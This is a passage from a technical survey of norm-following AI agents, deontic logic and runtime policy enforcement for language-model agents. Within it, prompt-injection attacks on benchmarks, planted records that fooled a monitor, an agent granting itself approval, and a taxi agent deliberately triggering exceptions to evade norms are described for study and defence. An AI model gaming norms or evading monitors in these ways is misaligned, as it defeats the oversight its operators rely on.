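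One example is a taxi that must take its passenger to the destination but must head for safety in a hurricane. If the passenger asks to go east and the taxi drives west, the passenger can ask why. The program then lists the facts it used, the norms that each direction breaks, and the comparison behind its choice, which is that driving west serves safety, and safety ranks above the duty to take the passenger east.

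Enforcing the norms in this test reduced deliveries from 98% to 55% over 100 episodes, because the taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out. With the supervisor, the taxi always headed for safety when it had to, whereas without it the taxi failed to do so an average of 6.97 times per episode. But breaches of the duty to be at the destination rose from 2.66 to 6.24 per episode, and total violations fell by only 29%. These totals are hard to interpret because the duty to be at the destination begins when the passenger gets in, so even a perfect trip breaks it at every step on the way. Requiring the taxi to arrive by a deadline instead would have avoided counting ordinary driving as a violation.

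### Advisers who argue about whether a norm applies

All these supervisors use a single rule book agreed on in advance. In Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO architecture, several stakeholders can instead disagree about when a norm has an exception. A program called an avatar represents each stakeholder and contains rules for deriving arguments from facts and a list of which arguments attack which others.

For example, a norm may forbid vehicles from stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar attacks this norm with the argument "this vehicle is a taxi", since taxis need to pick people up. The police avatar attacks that argument with "there is free parking nearby". A judge program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then rejects any argument attacked by an accepted one and accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, repeating these steps until nothing changes. Nothing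 attacks the parking argument, so the judge accepts it, rejects the taxi argument and upholds the norm. If the taxi has stopped on the road, the judge reports a violation.

The judge looks at the state an action has led to, so the avatars don't need to predict anything. The agent learns from the judge's reports to estimate future violations, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In Alcaraz's illustration, stopping for a customer is worth 100 points and driving on to the parking space at 70 km/h is worth 80, but each breaks a norm. The taxi therefore drives to the parking space at the legal limit of 50 km/h, which is worth 60 points.

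If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails. If the ranking does not settle the dispute, the judge treats the norm as not in force, so an unresolved disagreement always favours the agent. A designer may want the opposite default for serious norms.

After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private, and can reconnect them to investigate an accident. Alcaraz also lets an operator switch norms on or off manually, but suggests protecting the most sensitive norms from manual switching because an intruder could switch them too.

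Alcaraz tested the agent on a grid of ten by ten cells with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking spot, where picking them up cost 5 points more. There were four versions:

- In the basic version, the agent learned to avoid violations and earned 77 points out of a possible 79. It lost two because it could not tell exactly when morning ended and the taxi's hours of service began.
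- In the second, waiting without a passenger cost nothing. The agent earned the maximum of 140.5 points without a violation.
- In the third, the program sometimes enforced the speed limit even when an exception applied. The agent learned to obey it at those times.
- In the fourth, a short stretch of pavement offered a shortcut. The standard agent did not take it, while a variant that tolerated one expected violation did and earned more.

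The experiments show that an agent can learn from such a judge, but they don't show that argument improves on a single rule book, because both agents Alcaraz compared used the avatars and no norm involved more than three arguments besides itself.

### Agents that switch norms off

The agent achieved its perfect score in the second version by learning to wait until evening before picking anyone up, so that it could speed. The rules allow the taxi to exceed the speed limit if it has a passenger and is running late, which they define as carrying a passenger in the evening. Alcaraz calls the agent's strategy norm avoidance and compares it to that of people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

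The definition depends on three terms. An exception *defeats* a norm. An agent fails to *comply* if it does what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies. It *violates* the norm only if it fails to comply while no exception applies. Failing to comply with a defeated norm is norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse, of which there are two:

- Something other than the agent brought about the exception, and the agent could not have reached its goal while complying.
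- The agent brought about the exception on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have done so.

Read literally, Alcaraz's definition demands both excuses at once, but the worked cases accept either.

One of these cases is a tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. Suppose it can collect 40 passengers and leave on time, or wait for 55 and then speed to catch up:

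| Plan | Violations | Breaks a limit that it lifted itself | Passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, keep to the limit | 0 | No | 40 |
| Wait, then speed | 0 | Yes | 55 |
| Leave on time, then speed | 1 | No | 40 |

An agent that first minimises violations and then maximises passengers will wait and speed. Alcaraz's first remedy, Lex, adds a criterion between the two, minimising non-compliance with norms that the agent itself has defeated. With this criterion, the tram leaves on time. To apply it, the agent also learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to an exception. The agent is responsible for an exception if it could have taken another action that made the exception less likely.

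Lex fails when the agent isn't responsible but could still comply. If an obstacle blocks the road, a car may drive on the pavement, and Lex lets it do so even if there is a detour. The second remedy, Lex-C, also prefers the more compliant of two routes to a goal, so the car takes the detour.

Lex-C is too strict in a case about electricity. A household agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than its best share from a common pool. Taking less just to be allowed to buy cheap power and store it is avoidance, and all three remedies prevent it. But if the agent takes less in order to share with its neighbours, another of its goals, Alcaraz thinks it should be free to buy. Only the third remedy, Lex-O, allows this.

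Across six such cases, a policy that maximised reward alone behaved as Alcaraz wanted in one, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. Alcaraz built these tiny environments, which have no chance events, to cover the combinations in the definition. The scores therefore show that the remedies match the definition, but they show little about how well the remedies would work elsewhere. Lex-C and Lex-O also need a list of the agent's goals, and the verdict can depend on what is listed. In a variant of the tram case, serving more passengers at a busy stop is a goal in its own right, so the tram may wait there, but it must then make up the time by shortening its next stop rather than speeding.

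The definition also seems too broad for some ordinary permissions. Suppose the pharmacy agent must not disclose a record, with an exception if the customer consents. An agent that asks for consent in order to disclose the record has brought about the exception itself, so its disclosure counts as norm avoidance, even though the rule is meant to encourage asking. The designer can fix this by banning disclosure only when the customer has not consented, so that with consent there is no norm to defeat. Both rules permit the same disclosures, but only the second leaves the agent free to ask. Somebody who knows the purpose of each exception has to decide whether agents may try to bring it about.

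### Which claims the prover supports

In these systems, "provable compliance" applies to one action at a time. Given the labels that describe a state, the prover can show that the rules forbid an action, and its derivation can serve as a certificate. Training penalises an action only when such a proof exists, so actions that the rules don't cover, or that fall under two conflicting rules with neither ranked above the other, go unpenalised.

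An agent can break a norm even when the prover's verdict is correct. In 1,000 games with both training and filtering, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, another that became scared as he reached it. The verdict that nothing forbade the move was correct under the labels available to the prover. Whether such labels can be trusted is a separate problem.

Neufeld's theorem about penalties covers whole policies, but only those that are optimal with respect to the penalties, and training may not find one. In the small maze, the agent trained with norms but run without a filter still ate about 142 ghosts in 1,000 games, and nobody proved how many of these violations were unavoidable. A filter ensures that the agent takes a compliant action whenever the supervisor finds one, but it doesn't keep the agent out of corridors where no compliant action will be available.

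Checking a whole policy requires a model of the agent's environment, whereas the supervisor needs only labels for the current state. A designer can therefore use the supervisor without such a model, but its proofs can cover only the next action.

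## Checking the actions of language-model agents against formal policies

The supervisor that guarded Pac-Man could list every available move and remove the forbidden ones. Nobody can list in advance everything a language-model agent might do, because it acts by writing requests to tools, such as an email program or a database. But each request names a tool and its arguments, so another program can read it before anything happens. A common design in 2026 works as follows:

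1. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts the request.
2. The gateway describes the request as structured data: who is asking, for which action, on which object.
3. A policy engine outside the language model compares this description with written rules.
4. The gateway either runs the request or returns a refusal to the agent.

A malicious email may lead the model to request a forbidden transfer, but the policy engine will still block it unless the email also changes the facts that the engine reads. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a product of this kind in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to AWS, the product checks all tool traffic that passes through the gateway, so if the agent can reach a tool by another route, those calls are not checked.

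### What allow-or-deny rules can express

Amazon's engine uses Cedar, a language for access rules. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), each rule permits or forbids certain users to perform certain actions on certain resources, and can add conditions with "when" and "unless". An example rule from AWS permits a refund agent to process refunds under $500.

According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, Cedar's engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a ban always overrides a permission. A permission to disclose a record under a court order therefore can't override a general ban on disclosure, as it could in defeasible deontic logic. The designer has to write the exception into the ban with "unless".

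Cedar can only allow or deny a request, but many workplace rules also attach a duty to an allowed action. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compliance officer who may read a regulated dataset but must log the access within 60 seconds. Cedar cannot express this duty, so the designer has to add a separate rule that checks whether the log entry exists.

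### Duties, waivers and priorities in AgenticRei

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype called AgenticRei to fill this gap. It uses Rei, an older policy language based on deontic logic, which has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and "dispensations" that waive an obligation. In one example, an agent may install software on a company's managed computers but must then notify the head of information security:

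1. The gateway turns the agent's request into a triple of subject, action and resource, here the agent, "install" and the computer.
2. The engine finds a permission that covers managed computers, and a duty to notify attached to it.
3. The gateway runs the installation and adds the text of the duty to the result that the agent receives.
4. A separate program records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses it.

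Joshi and colleagues describe the installation as permitted only if the agent accepts the duty. But in this procedure, the agent learns of the duty along with the result, after the software has been installed.

Another example concerns exporting data. A company-wide rule bans the export of regulated datasets. A second rule permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance authority that the policy names, and a third ranks this permission above the ban. The gateway discards credentials from other issuers before the engine sees the request. The rules give these verdicts:

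| Dataset | Credential | Rules that match | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated | From the named authority | Ban and permission | Permitted, because the permission outranks the ban |
| Regulated | None, or from another issuer | Ban | Prohibited |
| Not regulated | Any | None | Denied by default |

Joshi and colleagues seem to go too far in considering this policy impossible to express in an engine like Cedar. A Cedar designer could forbid the export of regulated data "unless" the agent's token comes from the named authority, which would give the same verdicts for regulated data. But this version would lack the separate priority rule, which a higher authority can inspect and change without rewriting the ban.

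AgenticRei can also reason about classes of data. If its rules ban reading protected health information, and its definitions list treatment plans as a kind of protected health information, the ban covers treatment plans even if no rule mentions them by name. When the company adds a new kind of record to that class, the ban automatically covers it too.

A waiver, or dispensation, cancels a duty without affecting the permission it came with. In a banking example, an agent may make a large payment if the treasury approves, and must then report it to a government agency. If the recipient belongs to a legally exempt class, a dispensation removes the duty to report. The 15-day deadline for the report appears only in a comment, which the reasoner does not interpret, so another part of the system has to supply the deadline.

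In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including less than 1 millisecond for the engine's query. The prototype still simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues have not yet connected it to the software that companies use to run agents.

### Deny by default

The last row of the export table may surprise a designer, because it shows that nobody can export even a harmless dataset under these rules. The policy doesn't prohibit such exports, but its only permission covers regulated data, and the engine denies any action that the policy doesn't permit.

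An engine that allows actions by default requires only weak permission, meaning that no rule prohibits the action, while one that denies by default requires strong permission, meaning that a rule expressly permits it. The designer has to choose the default, because the rules can't determine what happens when no rule applies. An engine that denies by default also refuses actions that no rule covers, so not every refusal in a log is an attempted violation. AgenticRei helps distinguish these cases by reporting "prohibited" and "denied by default" separately, but it also reports "denied by default" when the engine crashes or takes too long.

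The same rules can give opposite results under different defaults. *Brain API* (2026) describes a system meant to apply one set of controls to many kinds of software, some of which allow requests by default. Under that default, Cedar rules would allow every request they did not forbid. The system's translation of Cedar agreed with the original on 78 of 81 test requests, but a program that refused everything would have agreed on 71, because Cedar allowed only ten. The translation allowed seven of those ten.

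A designer can also reverse the default with one rule that permits every action. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes Cedar rules for a clinical agent that start this way and rely on later bans. This makes the agent more useful, but it also allows any dangerous action the designer forgot to ban.

Denying by default can stop an agent from carrying out its duties. AgenticRei's published software policy permits installation but contains no permission to send the required notification. Unless the engine treats an obligation as a permission, it will block that notification. SDL rules out this conflict with axiom D, under which whatever is obligatory is permitted. A designer who keeps duties and permissions in separate lists has to check that every duty is also permitted.

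### Blocking an act and getting one done

A gateway can enforce a ban just by withholding the request. A duty requires somebody to act, and the gateway can't make a language model write the right request. AgenticRei can issue a duty to notify the head of security, time the agent and alert a person if the agent fails, but it still depends on the agent to fulfill the duty. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this difference between bans and duties.

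*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) explains the difference between enforcing bans and enforcing required actions by what a system lets its enforcer do. An enforcer can suppress an action if the system requests approval before performing it, and can cause an action if the system provides a command for it. To enforce a ban on using data without consent, the enforcer must be able to suppress the use. To ensure that the system erases data, it needs a command that erases particular items.

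The gateway can enforce some duties by carrying them out itself. For example, if a fixed message to the head of security is enough, the gateway can send it without involving the agent. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) takes this approach to record-keeping. When its rules allow a request to summarize an employee's contract, they also require an audit, which the surrounding system carries out. This approach doesn't work for duties that need judgment, such as explaining a leak to a customer.

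A designer can also make a duty a condition for something the agent is trying to do. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a list of required steps from the user's request. A final gate accepts the agent's claim to have finished only when the tool results show that it completed those steps. This gives an agent that is trying to finish an incentive to complete them, but it has no effect on one that stops without claiming to have finished.

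*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant with a checker that simulates the agent's proposed actions and works out what else the policy would then require. If the agent proposes opening all the windows halfway while the air conditioning is on, the checker requires it to close them again.

Agents may omit required actions more often than they take forbidden ones. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) examined coding agents on a benchmark of real software tasks, counting only runs that produced working code. With GLM-5.3, 56.92% of these runs omitted a necessary safety step and 30.00% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. Another language model assigned these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

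In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to a website's login but never made the server reject expired sessions. A policy engine would catch this only if somebody had written a rule about expired sessions. Guard models, language models that monitor an agent for unsafe behavior, don't need such a rule, but on 240 runs that software engineers had checked, the best existing model found only 48.97% of the unfulfilled duties. A model that Feng and colleagues trained for this purpose found 57.52%.

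### Tracing where an action came from

Some bans depend on more than the current request. Suppose the pharmacy agent reads a supplier's web page, then a patient's record, and then sends an email to an outside address. Each step may be harmless, but the page could have contained an instruction to send the record. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which checks for such combinations. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language originally designed for querying databases:

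`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule blocks action *a* if every condition to the right of ":-" is true, meaning that *a* sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret. Other rules define untrusted input as tainted, along with anything that depends on it directly or indirectly. To apply these rules, FORGE keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each later event. The check always reaches a verdict, because evaluating such Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always ends.

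FORGE blocks an action if it can derive Deny, and allows it if it can derive only Allow. If it can derive neither, it applies a default that the designer chooses. Its guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts in the graph are accurate.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with several sets of rules:

| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Secret data leaked, in 5 attacked runs | 5 | 0 |
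| Unauthorized database queries, in 15 runs of a drug-safety system | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |

The customer-service agents did better with FORGE because each refusal comes with an explanation, so they could correct a mistake and try again. But on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that agents read, agents completed about a quarter fewer legitimate tasks with FORGE. Under a stricter policy, which refuses important actions once an agent has read anything untrusted, the attack success rate fell to 0.6%, but agents completed only 33.2% of the tasks. The policy in the table is based on where each argument of a request came from, so an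 agent can read an untrusted page and still pay a bill that the user asked it to pay.

FORGE's median decision time in the customer-service tests was less than a millisecond. The few attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't monitor in that test.

### Five general formulas on recorded runs

Palumbo and colleagues wrote separate rules for each test. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked instead how well five general formulas would do everywhere. They applied them to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agent. The formula about destroying data is typical:

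G ∀a (destructive(a) → ONCE approved(a))

Here G means "always" and ONCE means "now or at some earlier moment", so every destructive action needs a prior approval. The other four formulas apply the same condition to disabling protections, spending money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. The paper calls these formulas obligations, but each one bans acting without approval, so an agent that did nothing would satisfy all five.

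The formulas flagged 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which a series of harmless-looking steps leads to a harmful one. They also flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo, usually before the harmful step. But they flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, far too many for a program that blocks actions automatically. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the formulas to select runs for people to review.

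The problem was that the recordings contained almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. Without approvals, the formula above reduces to "never do anything destructive", which a list of forbidden tools could also express. The monitoring software wasn't at fault, since three independently run monitors, one of them with a verified core, flagged exactly the same STAC attacks.

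More specific formulas did better where the recordings contained enough information. One flagged a bank transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the customer's account data. Another flagged an email only if the recipient wasn't in an existing directory:

| Formula | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
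| Any sending of data without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

These refinements create a new weakness, because an attacker may influence the records that make a payee "known". When Kekatos and colleagues planted text that resembled a genuine entry, the monitor stopped flagging 94% of the suspicious transfers and 99% of the suspicious emails. They fixed this by changing the monitor to accept a name only if it came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the tested tricks then worked, and the monitor detected as many attacks as before.

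None of the three attack benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined records the time of each action, so they could not test rules with time limits on them. On logs they wrote themselves, with a 24-hour limit, the monitor correctly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve facts about each event, including its time, the recipient, any approval, and the state of the system before and after. The benchmarks must also give users a chance to approve actions. In a customer-service benchmark that does, 52.5% of the runs contained an explicit approval before the agent changed anything.

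### Rules about place, time and text

A rule can also depend on where something is and on what a document means. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft that may carry only medical cargo when it has protective medical markings. An agent requests the markings, plans a route across the front line and changes the cargo list, which now has a note mentioning ammunition. Each step is acceptable by itself, but together they would make the crossing a violation.

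The system divides such rules among three monitors. The first tracks places and routes, including the networks that data can reach, the second checks the order and timing of events, and the third examines text. Each monitor gives one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The worst verdict determines the result. The text monitor gives a "presumably" verdict when it relies on suggestive words instead of an official marking. The operator decides whether "presumably violated" should block an action or refer it to a person.

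The monitors for place and time are separate because data may reach a forbidden network through an arbitrarily long chain of open connections. No single formula in the temporal logic they use can describe such chains for networks of every size. Datalog can describe them, so FORGE can trace tainted data through any number of steps.

Each monitor alone let at least seven of nine attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped every attack without refusing any of nine harmless runs, provided that "presumably violated" was enough to block an action. A simpler guard that judged each request in isolation missed six attacks and refused three harmless runs. These results somewhat overstate the system's performance, because its designers also wrote the attacks, and an attacker could evade the text monitor's fixed word list by rephrasing.

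The designers also ran 400 simulated missions in which a simple planner had to deliver a casualty's medical record. Without the monitors, the planner always delivered the record but broke a rule in 77.0% of missions. With the monitors, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85.0% of missions. In the remaining missions, no permitted destination was reachable.

Those abandoned missions count as compliant because every rule in the system concerns the past or the present. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot express "the casualty must reach a surgical facility". As with the five general formulas, an agent that does nothing violates no rule.

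They also attacked the monitoring and found two faults. Three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without going through the check on places, and the agent could grant itself the authority it needed to release a record. They repaired the second fault by recording who issues each approval and ignoring approvals from the agent. This matters because, in one STAC attack in the replay study, a call to a confirmation tool counted as approval, so the formula didn't flag the deletion that followed.

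### After a breach

Suppose that one of the pharmacy's records has already leaked, and the agent now ought to withdraw it and notify the customer. Defeasible deontic logic can derive the duty to notify from a rule about forbidden disclosures. The newer systems give only partial substitutes:

| System | What it can do about the notice |
|---|---|
| Cedar | Allow the agent to send it |
| AgenticRei | Track the duty and raise an alert if it is late, but its published examples attach duties only to permitted actions |
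| FORGE | Refuse other actions until the agent has sent it, if a designer writes such a rule |
| Multi-aspect monitor | Make it a condition for later actions, but not require it by a future deadline |
| TraceGrant | Refuse to accept the task as finished without it, if the list of required steps includes it |

AgenticRei comes closest because it already represents duties and deadlines, but it attaches duties to permitted actions, and a leak is not one. TraceGrant draws up its list before the agent reads any outside data, so the list is unlikely to include a notice about an unexpected leak. The more theoretical *Obligation-Producing Actions* also leaves violations and the duties that follow from them to future work.

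A gateway can also obstruct the repair. If two records have leaked and the agent can withdraw only one at a time, the pharmacy is still in violation after the first withdrawal. An engine that allows only actions leading to a fully compliant state would therefore prevent the agent from starting the repair.

*SiLR* (2026) presents a gate that checks the actions of agents operating critical infrastructure, such as power networks. The gate can accept an action that leaves the system unsafe if the action makes progress toward recovery. To judge progress, it compares the violations in each part of the system separately instead of adding them into one score. According to the paper, a single score can leave the agent stuck before the system has fully recovered.

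The idea is the same as in Hansson's ranking of worlds, where some bad outcomes are better than others. But SiLR checks only the actions that an agent proposes, so if the agent proposes nothing, the leaked records stay public.

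## What a proof of compliance must contain

The gateways in the previous section determine for themselves whether an action complies, so they can enforce only rules that a program can decide immediately. The alternative is to require the agent to prove that its action complies, so that the gateway only has to check the proof, which is easier. George Necula applied this idea to software in 1997 with "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof of safety that the recipient checks before running the code.

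Two proposals extend the idea to AI agents. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) would have an agent attach a compact cryptographic proof that its action satisfies a formal specification. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) would require every tool call to include a full proof written for the proof checker Lean.

### An agent that must prove each step

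In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the passport go only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and runs a tool call only after checking its proof of compliance. If the agent tries to book an unrated hotel because the hotel pays a commission, it can't produce a valid proof. The same is true if an email tells it to send the passport somewhere else. The Airlock blocks both actions without having to detect the bribe or the attack.

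The Airlock also writes the statement that the agent has to prove. Otherwise the agent could prove something true but irrelevant. For every state of affairs that the agent can't rule out, the proof must show two things:

- The model of the tool covers this call.
- Every state that the model allows during the call satisfies the contract.

The model must cover the call because, if it allowed no states for that call, "every state it allows satisfies the contract" would be trivially true, and the Airlock would approve a call nobody knew anything about. SDL without axiom D fails in the same way when no world is acceptable. The world can also change while the agent is writing its proof, so the proof must cover a stated number of the Airlock's steps during that time.

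These are classical proofs that treat the contract as a hard constraint. The agent never has to show what it must do after a breach, and any exception must be written into the constraint from the start. Rule books with exceptions and priorities need a different kind of proof.

### A new fact can overturn a valid proof

A classical proof remains valid whatever else we learn, because it depends only on the premises it uses. In defeasible logic, a proof must also account for every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. In *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, Maher writes such proofs as lists of marked lines. +Δ means that a statement follows from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂ means that it holds defeasibly. −Δ and −∂ mean that the proof has shown the statement to be unprovable in the corresponding sense.

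Let a be "the agent may disclose the record", and suppose the pharmacy has three rules:

- r₁: ⇒ ¬a. Disclosure is normally not allowed.
- r₂: consent ⇒ a. It is allowed if the customer has consented.
- r₃: withdrawn ⇒ ¬a. It is not allowed if the customer has withdrawn consent.

The priorities are r₂ > r₁ and r₃ > r₂, and the only fact is that the customer has consented. This is a complete certificate for disclosure:

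1. +Δ consent, because it is a fact, and therefore +∂ consent.
2. −Δ withdrawn, because it is not a fact and no strict rule supports it.
3. −∂ withdrawn, by line 2 and because no defeasible rule supports it either.
4. −Δ ¬a, because it is not a fact and no strict rule supports it.
5. +∂ a. By line 1, r₂ applies. Of the two opposing rules, r₁ is weaker than r₂, and r₃ does not apply, by line 3. Line 4 excludes a definite proof of the opposite.

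Now the customer withdraws consent. Line 2 is no longer true, so lines 3 and 5 fail too. A new certificate can show +∂ ¬a, because r₃ applies and outranks r₂. The old certificate was correct when the agent produced it.

If the pharmacy had written "consent → a" as a strict rule, the proof would have had only two lines, +Δ consent and +Δ a. Both would still have held after the withdrawal, and the agent could have kept disclosing the record with a valid proof.

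Lines 2 to 5 of the defeasible certificate depend on the absence of certain facts and rules. A checker needs the complete list of facts to confirm that "withdrawn" is not among them, and the complete rule book to confirm that r₁ and r₃ are the only opposing rules. A certificate therefore has to identify the exact versions of the facts, rules and priorities that it relies on. A designer could do this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.

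The certificate also has to match each opposing rule with an answer, because the answers may come from different rules. Maher uses the platypus as an example. It is a monotreme and has fur, which suggest that it is a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which suggest that it isn't. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule. Neither winning rule outranks both opponents, but together they prove that the platypus is a mammal.

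Explanations written for people usually contain less than a proof of compliance. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) defines an explanation as the norms, principles and priorities behind the accepted argument and the arguments that defend it. For the pharmacy's disclosure, this would include the consent rule but not r₃, which supports no accepted argument. That is enough for a customer who asks why the agent shared the record, but not for a checker, which must confirm that r₃ doesn't apply.

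Sometimes no certificate exists even though the answer seems obvious. Suppose two linked records each count as confidential if the other does, and nothing else makes either one confidential. A person would conclude that neither is. Maher's logic doesn't detect such loops, so it can't prove −∂ for either record, and a rule against disclosing confidential records still blocks disclosure.

### Asking for a proof that lasts

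A cautious designer might accept only certificates that no further fact could overturn. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) calls an explanation "stable" if it still holds after any consistent addition of facts that the rules mention. In the paper's example, the law forbids credit activities but permits them for people with a licence. Anyone who becomes insolvent is banned, and the ban outranks the licence. Insolvency is a stable explanation for forbidding the activities, because no rule outranks the ban. Having a licence does not stably explain why they are permitted, because the licence holder may turn out to be insolvent.

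Deciding whether an explanation is stable is co-NP-complete. If an explanation is unstable, one or more added facts can prove it quickly, but no known method can always quickly show that no such facts exist. Requiring stability would also be too strict. Most useful permissions have exceptions, so the pharmacy agent could hardly do anything.

A simpler remedy is to replace the missing fact with a positive, dated one, such as "at 10:02 the consent register showed no withdrawal". That statement remains true even if the customer withdraws consent at 10:05. The certificate proves that the disclosure complied with the register as it stood at 10:02, and the pharmacy has to decide how long the agent may rely on a single check of the register.

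### LogiKEy and the choice of logic

A checker also needs to know which logic a proof uses. *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for comparing logics before anyone relies on one. Its three layers contain the logic, the norms and the particular case, and all are written in higher-order logic, which can express general statements about properties and functions as well as about things.

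The method is to define each deontic operator by its meaning. A sentence becomes a property that some worlds have and others lack. SDL's truth condition for Op, for example, becomes:

O p := λw. ∀v (R w v → p v)

Here R w v means that v is acceptable from w, and λw means "the property of being a w such that". With this definition, a general-purpose theorem prover can reason about duties as ordinary mathematics. To try another logic, the designer changes the definitions and, if necessary, the form of the conditional duties.

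Besides provers, the designer can use model finders, which search for situations showing that the premises are consistent or that a conclusion doesn't follow. Neither kind of search is sure to end, because higher-order logic is undecidable. The model finders also consider only finite models, so they gave no useful answers in a student's experiment with a version of stit logic that needs infinite ones.

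The main test case comes from European data protection law, with one added norm and one fact:

1. The company must process personal data lawfully.
2. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them.
3. If it has processed data lawfully, it must keep them, under an agreement with the customer.
4. It has processed the data of a customer called Peter unlawfully.

This is Chisholm's paradox in a realistic setting. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, report results for two further logics:

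| Logic | What the tools found |
|---|---|
| SDL | A contradiction, with duties to erase the data, to keep them and to kill someone called Mary |
| Åqvist's system E, a logic for ranked worlds | A model of all four statements, and no duty to kill Mary |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | No contradiction, and a duty to erase the data |
| Input/output logic | A duty to erase the data, and the intended "no" to two other queries |

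System E avoids the absurd duty, but as with Jones, the duties it derives depend on the condition. The company ought to erase the data given that they were processed unlawfully, but ought to keep them given only that they are protected. A certificate must therefore also state the condition for each duty.

The SDL proofs list the premises they use. The proof that the company must erase the data uses the rule about unlawful processing and the fact of the breach. The proof that it must keep the data uses the rules about lawful processing and keeping. A checker would accept either proof by itself, so here too it should require a model of the premises as well.

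Steen and Fuenmayor make it even easier to change the logic. A designer writes the norms once, in a neutral form, and selects SDL, system E or Carmo and Jones's logic with one line at the top of the file. For SDL, their program translates both of Chisholm's conditionals with "ought" after the "if". That translation should be consistent, but the prover Leo-III reported a contradiction.

The result makes sense if the prover treated every line of the file as true in all worlds. "Jones does not go" would then also be true in the ideal worlds, where he has to go. If so, a certificate needs to mark each fact as describing either the actual situation or every possible one. As with the student who ought to get a C, a proof that passes every check can still depend on a bad axiom.

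### Formalizing the doctrine of double effect

These examples concern single rules, but researchers have also formalized a whole ethical principle. The doctrine of double effect says when someone may do something that has both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, have a program test four conditions:

- The action is not forbidden.
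- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a fixed amount.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

The formalization leaves out a further condition, that the agent would rather not be in this situation at all, because it was too hard to express formally.

To test whether a bad effect is a means, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in it. If the good effect then no longer happens, the bad effect was a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord apply this test to two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. Without this person, switching would still save the two, so the death is a side effect and the action passes. In the other, the agent can stop the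 trolley by pushing the third person in front of it. Without this person, nothing would stop the trolley, so the action fails. The program took about half a second to test the means condition in the first case and much less in the second.

The program receives most of the ethics as input. Someone has to supply the list of forbidden actions, the value of each effect, the margin by which good must outweigh bad, and how far ahead to look. In the trolley problems, each death counts as −1 and the margin is 0.5. The duty to save the two people is also an input, and the program derives the intention to save them from the agent's belief that it has this duty.

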